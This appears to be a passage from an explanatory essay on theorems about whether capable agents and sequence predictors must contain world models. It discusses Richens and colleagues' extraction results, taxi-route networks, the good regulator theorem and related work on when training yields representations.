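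An agent that only has to reach destinations doesn't need to learn a map. Suppose it sees which intersection it is at and which exits are legal, but doesn't know where they lead, and it takes the exits at each intersection in rotation. On a finite map it must visit some intersection infinitely often. It therefore takes each exit there infinitely often, so it also visits the neighbouring intersections infinitely often, then their neighbours, and so on. If every intersection is reachable from every other, the agent eventually reaches every destination. Its failure rate on these goals is zero, even though its choices contain no information about where the streets lead.

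The taxi networks can't rely on this strategy, because they have at most 100 moves and never see where they are. Their task is harder, and good answers to it would reveal more. If a network gave the shortest route between every pair of intersections, anyone could copy out the map. A street runs east from A to B wherever the route from A to B is just "east, end". (This would miss only streets that aren't the shortest way between their own ends.)

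None of the three networks is that good. Vafa and colleagues report that, for random pairs of intersections, about 80% of the routes produced by the network trained on random walks are valid, compared with 75% for the one trained on shortest paths and 65% for the one trained on noisy shortest paths. The training data also contained no one-turn rides, so the networks were not trained on the questions that would reveal the map most directly.

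### Next-step goals and next-token prediction

Theorem 2 does not apply to next-token predictors, even though they also look one step ahead. The agent in Theorem 2 sees the current state before every choice, so it never has to work out where its last action took it. It can therefore be optimal for every next-step goal without encoding any transitions. A predictor receives only the tokens. To identify the legal moves after RR on the three-position line, it has to account for where two moves to the right lead. A predictor that identifies the legal next tokens exactly after every prefix therefore recovers the whole DFA.

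The result for predictors no longer holds once prediction is slightly inexact, as the uniform guesser in cumulative Connect-4 shows. Theorem 1 still gives a useful bound for imperfect agents because its condition applies to every goal separately, so an agent can't make up for failures on hard goals by succeeding on easy ones. The next-token test averages over prefixes, so a predictor can make up for failures on hard prefixes by succeeding on easy ones.

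### One question per street

On a street map, a turn either leads to a given intersection or it doesn't, so the probability P of reaching it is always 0 or 1. The error bound in Theorem 1 contains the factor P(1 − P), so the bound is zero for any failure rate δ below 1. The street map could therefore be recovered exactly from the policy of an agent that is competent at deeper goals. *General agents contain world models* notes that the bound is zero in such cases but doesn't apply it to the taxi networks, so what follows is a deduction.

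A single try is enough. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether turning east at intersection A leads to B. The investigator starts the agent at an intersection where north and south are both legal, and gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- go north first, then eventually turn east at A, and next be anywhere except B;
- go south first, then eventually turn east at A, and next be at B.

The first alternative is impossible if the tested turn leads to B, and the second is impossible if it doesn't. An agent with a failure rate below 1 has to pick the possible one, so its own first turn shows whether the tested turn leads to B. Each alternative has three sub-goals, so the agent needs competence only up to depth three. The investigator can find where a turn leads in at most 13 questions by replacing B with a set of intersections and repeatedly halving the set. With 4,580 intersections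 and eight directions, recovering the whole map takes fewer than 480,000 questions.

An agent that answers one of these questions wrongly has chosen an alternative that can't succeed, so its failure rate on that goal is 1. The taxi networks can't take such goals as input, but someone could build an agent around one of them. If the agent had no other information about the streets and the network's weights didn't determine the map, there would be at least one goal of depth three at which it always failed. This applies most clearly to the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths, which seem to lack most of the map.

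Detours are the closest thing in the experiments to deeper goals. The goal "start by going north, then reach D" has depth two, and each further forced turn adds one. When a tenth of the turns were random detours, no more than 8% of those two networks' routes were valid. This agrees with the deduction, but it is also direct evidence, independent of the theorem, that the networks can't handle such goals.

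### Checking the deduction's assumptions

In a deterministic world, a deterministic agent either achieves a goal or doesn't, so its failure rate on any achievable goal is 0 or 1. An agent meets the requirement of a failure rate below 1 on every achievable goal only if it never fails at any of them. All three taxi networks fail on some ordinary rides, so their worst-case failure rate is already 1 at depth one. The deduction therefore can't be used to distinguish a network with one wrong street from a network with no map.

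An average failure rate would be more informative, but only if the questions are chosen well. There are about 168 million combinations of an intersection, a direction and a possible next intersection, and only 9,846 of them are real streets. If questions were drawn at random from these combinations, an agent that always bets that the street doesn't exist would fail about once in 17,000 questions without knowing any streets. Using equal numbers of real and invented streets would avoid this.

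Theorem 1 also assumes that every state is reachable from every other. Vafa and colleagues don't say whether this holds for Manhattan's one-way streets. It can't hold for the states they define, because these include the destination, which never changes during a ride. It also fails because an illegal turn leads to the reject state, which has no way out. The first step is to treat the destination as part of the goal and only the intersection as the state. The one-try version then requires only that the agent can reach A after either first turn, because it never has to return to A.

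The agent in the theorem is given its current intersection, while a taxi network has to infer it from the origin and its turns. This makes competence harder to achieve, but it doesn't change what an investigator can learn from the first turn, because the network is given its position at the origin. The theorem also has no time limit, so an investigator working with 100-move rides would need to choose starting points near A.

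### What "contain" means

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy determines the transition probabilities (Theorem 1). They call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They say this proves only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

For example, suppose a device takes a fraction and reports whether its square is greater than 2. By asking about 1.4, 1.5, 1.41, 1.42 and so on, anyone can find the square root of 2 to as many digits as they like. The device doesn't have to store the root, since it can square each fraction and compare the result with 2, but it does have to store something from which the root follows. Similarly, an agent covered by Theorem 1 must store something from which the transition probabilities follow, but a list of the right first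 action for every goal would be enough. The agent doesn't need a component that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.

Richens and colleagues also argue that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because the activations determine the policy. This is true of the activations on all goals taken together, since an investigator recovers the model by running the agent on many goals and comparing its choices. The activations on any single run might contain only a comparison between two options, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe will find transition probabilities in them.

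An agent can also have a model that its choices don't reveal. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that the extraction procedure may underestimate how much an agent knows about its environment if the agent plans badly, and that probing may work better in that case. The taxi network trained on random walks is probably an example. Beckmann and colleagues could read most of the streets from its activations, but it fails too often for Theorem 1 to give a useful bound.

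### Whether the goals put the model there

One might object that a policy defined over so many goals contains the transition probabilities almost by construction. Cifuentes comes close to making this objection, but there seems to be no published exchange about it.

The original paper contains a partial reply. The proof needs only a few goals, and the experiments succeed with a different set. Richens and colleagues take this as a sign that some small sets of simple tasks require enough knowledge of the world to support any other task. Theorem 2 strengthens the reply by showing that being optimal for many goals doesn't by itself mean a policy contains a world model. In a world with 20 states, there are more than a million possible sets of target states, and an agent can be optimal for all of these next-step goals without its policy determining any transition probability.

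The reply is weaker against the complaint about which goals the proof uses, since these ask about the probability almost directly. Agents usually train on more ordinary tasks, and a single task can't be enough if only the agent's choices count. *How much information does an optimal policy contain* measures what an optimal policy for one reward function reveals about its environment. With n states and m actions, the answer is n log₂ m bits, which is also the most that any choice of one action per state could convey. For 20 states and 5 actions this is 46 bits. Even if nothing in that world is random, describing where every action leads takes 432 bits, so an investigator would need the policies for at least ten such tasks. (Letcher and colleagues could sometimes manage with one goal because they used the agent's Q-values, which carry more information than its choices.)

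### The good regulator theorem

The idea that competence requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) to have proved it for anything that keeps a system under control, and concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

In their setting, an event S happens in the system, the regulator responds with an action R, and the two together produce an outcome Z. The regulator is successful if the entropy of the outcomes,

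H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

is as low as possible, which means that the outcomes vary as little as possible. The theorem says that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to the same event with the same action. In other words, R = h(S) for some function h.

To prove this, suppose that, for some event, the regulator chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome lowers the entropy. For example, going from 60/40 to 70/30 reduces it from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. So the most successful regulators never mix actions that lead to different outcomes. If they mix actions that lead to the same outcome, they can drop all but one without changing the entropy.

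The theorem proves much less than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to the simplest optimal regulators, as Conant and Ashby say, and "model" means only that there is a function h from the system's events to the regulator's actions. They claim an isomorphism, or one-to-one match, in the abstract, but h may assign the same action to different events. Richens and colleagues object that h can even be constant. If one heater setting keeps a room at 35 degrees in any weather, a regulator that always uses this setting is optimal, even though the room is far too hot. It also counts as a model of the weather despite ignoring it.

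For sequence predictors, the theorem is either trivial or close to a test covered earlier. If S is the prefix, any network that always outputs its most probable token satisfies R = h(S), so even an untrained Othello-GPT would count as a model of its input. If S is the board, R = h(S) means that the network makes the same move after any two move lists that lead to the same board. Compression precision measures something similar, and the uniform guesser passes that test for the same reason that the constant regulator counts as a model.

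*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes the 1970 paper as notoriously hard to read and says people still debate whether it proves its main claim. *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points to the many systems in artificial life research that perform tasks with no apparent model. It proves a different result, that an observer can interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment, which makes the model partly a matter of interpretation.

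### Storing information before knowing the task

In 2021 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, criticised the theorem on similar grounds and proposed a stronger version, the "Gooder Regulator" theorem. His regulator has imperfect information about the system. It sees data X, stores a summary M, and only then receives a second input Y that sets the task. Suppose the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in beliefs about the system changes the best action in at least one of them. The regulator can then perform optimally only if M determines the full probability distribution over the system's states given X. If M contains no more than it needs, it contains exactly this distribution.

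The dealer with two biased coins makes a good example. A player who only ever has to call the next toss needs to remember whether coin A is more likely than coin B. A player who may have to accept or refuse a bet at any odds needs the exact probability. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also allows for imperfect knowledge, but keeps entropy as the measure of success.)

For a sequence predictor, X is the prefix and Y is the tokens that follow it. This setup fits a recurrent network better than a transformer, because a transformer can look back at the earlier tokens. The same is true of the explanation that Shai and colleagues gave for their RRXOR result. Wentworth's theorem also assumes optimal performance, which no trained network reaches.

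### Changing the environment instead of the goal

In their 2024 theorem, Richens and Everitt derive a causal model from an agent's ability to adapt to changes in its environment. Someone intervenes on the environment's variables and tells the agent what has changed. As in the later proof, they look for the point where the agent switches from one decision to another.

*General agents contain world models* compares the two results and concludes that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose the state at each step includes whether it is raining and whether the road is wet. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination at the next step, which is enough to plan for any goal, but they don't show whether rain makes the road wet or the other way round. An agent needs to know this only if someone interferes, for example by hosing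 down the road.

A detour changes a taxi's route but not the streets, so the detour test isn't a test of this kind. Closing a street would be, but the taxi networks have no input for street closures. To apply the causal theorem, researchers would need something like a network trained on rides that each come with a list of closed streets.

### Whether training leads to a world model

The theorems so far assume a competent agent and do not cover how it learned. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) ask when training will produce a world model, by which they mean a representation of the hidden variables behind the data. This is the first of the two senses of the term, a representation of the current state.

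Zhang and colleagues assume that d hidden bits, each +1 or −1, produce the input through an invertible function. The network then learns to compute several functions of this input, which they call tasks. Success on the tasks can't show that the network has found the true bits, because a scrambled version of them would work equally well. They therefore add an assumption about simplicity, which they measure by degree. One can write any function of such bits as a sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. Copying one bit has degree 1, while the product z₁z₂z₃, the parity of three bits, has degree 3. They assume that training finds the solution with the lowest total degree, counting both the shared representation and the functions built on it.

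Under these assumptions, the outcome depends on the tasks:

| Tasks | What the preference for low degree favours |
|---|---|
| A single task | Solving it directly, which never costs more than building a representation first |
| Many tasks that a representation makes simpler, with a total saving above d² | The shared representation |
| An unlimited number, with all functions equally likely | No representation over any other that keeps all the information |
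| An unlimited number, with simpler functions more likely | The true hidden bits, apart from their order and signs |

With ten hidden bits, for example, a representation that makes every task one degree simpler saves more complexity than it adds once there are more than 100 tasks. The guarantee in the last row requires that some tasks consist of outputting one of the hidden bits, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is often unnecessary. They also prove that the guarantee can fail if the network's architecture makes simple functions hard to compute.

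The paper treats next-token prediction as many tasks at once, so its result is closer to Othello-GPT's setting than any theorem about goals is. But the result still doesn't fit Othello-GPT, because it assumes that an invertible function generates the inputs from hidden bits, with only one input for each setting of the bits. Different move lists can lead to the same Othello board, so the hidden bits would have to record the order of play as well as the board. The guarantee therefore doesn't address whether a network treats two move lists alike when they lead to the same board.

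The condition on the number of tasks is also hard to meet. No task can become more than d degrees simpler, so the total reduction in degree can exceed d² only if there are more tasks than hidden bits. If predicting each of the 60 squares counts as one task, Othello-GPT has 60 tasks, but the board alone takes more than 60 bits to describe. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing to meet it doesn't imply that Othello-GPT should have failed to learn the board, but this theorem can't explain why the network succeeded.
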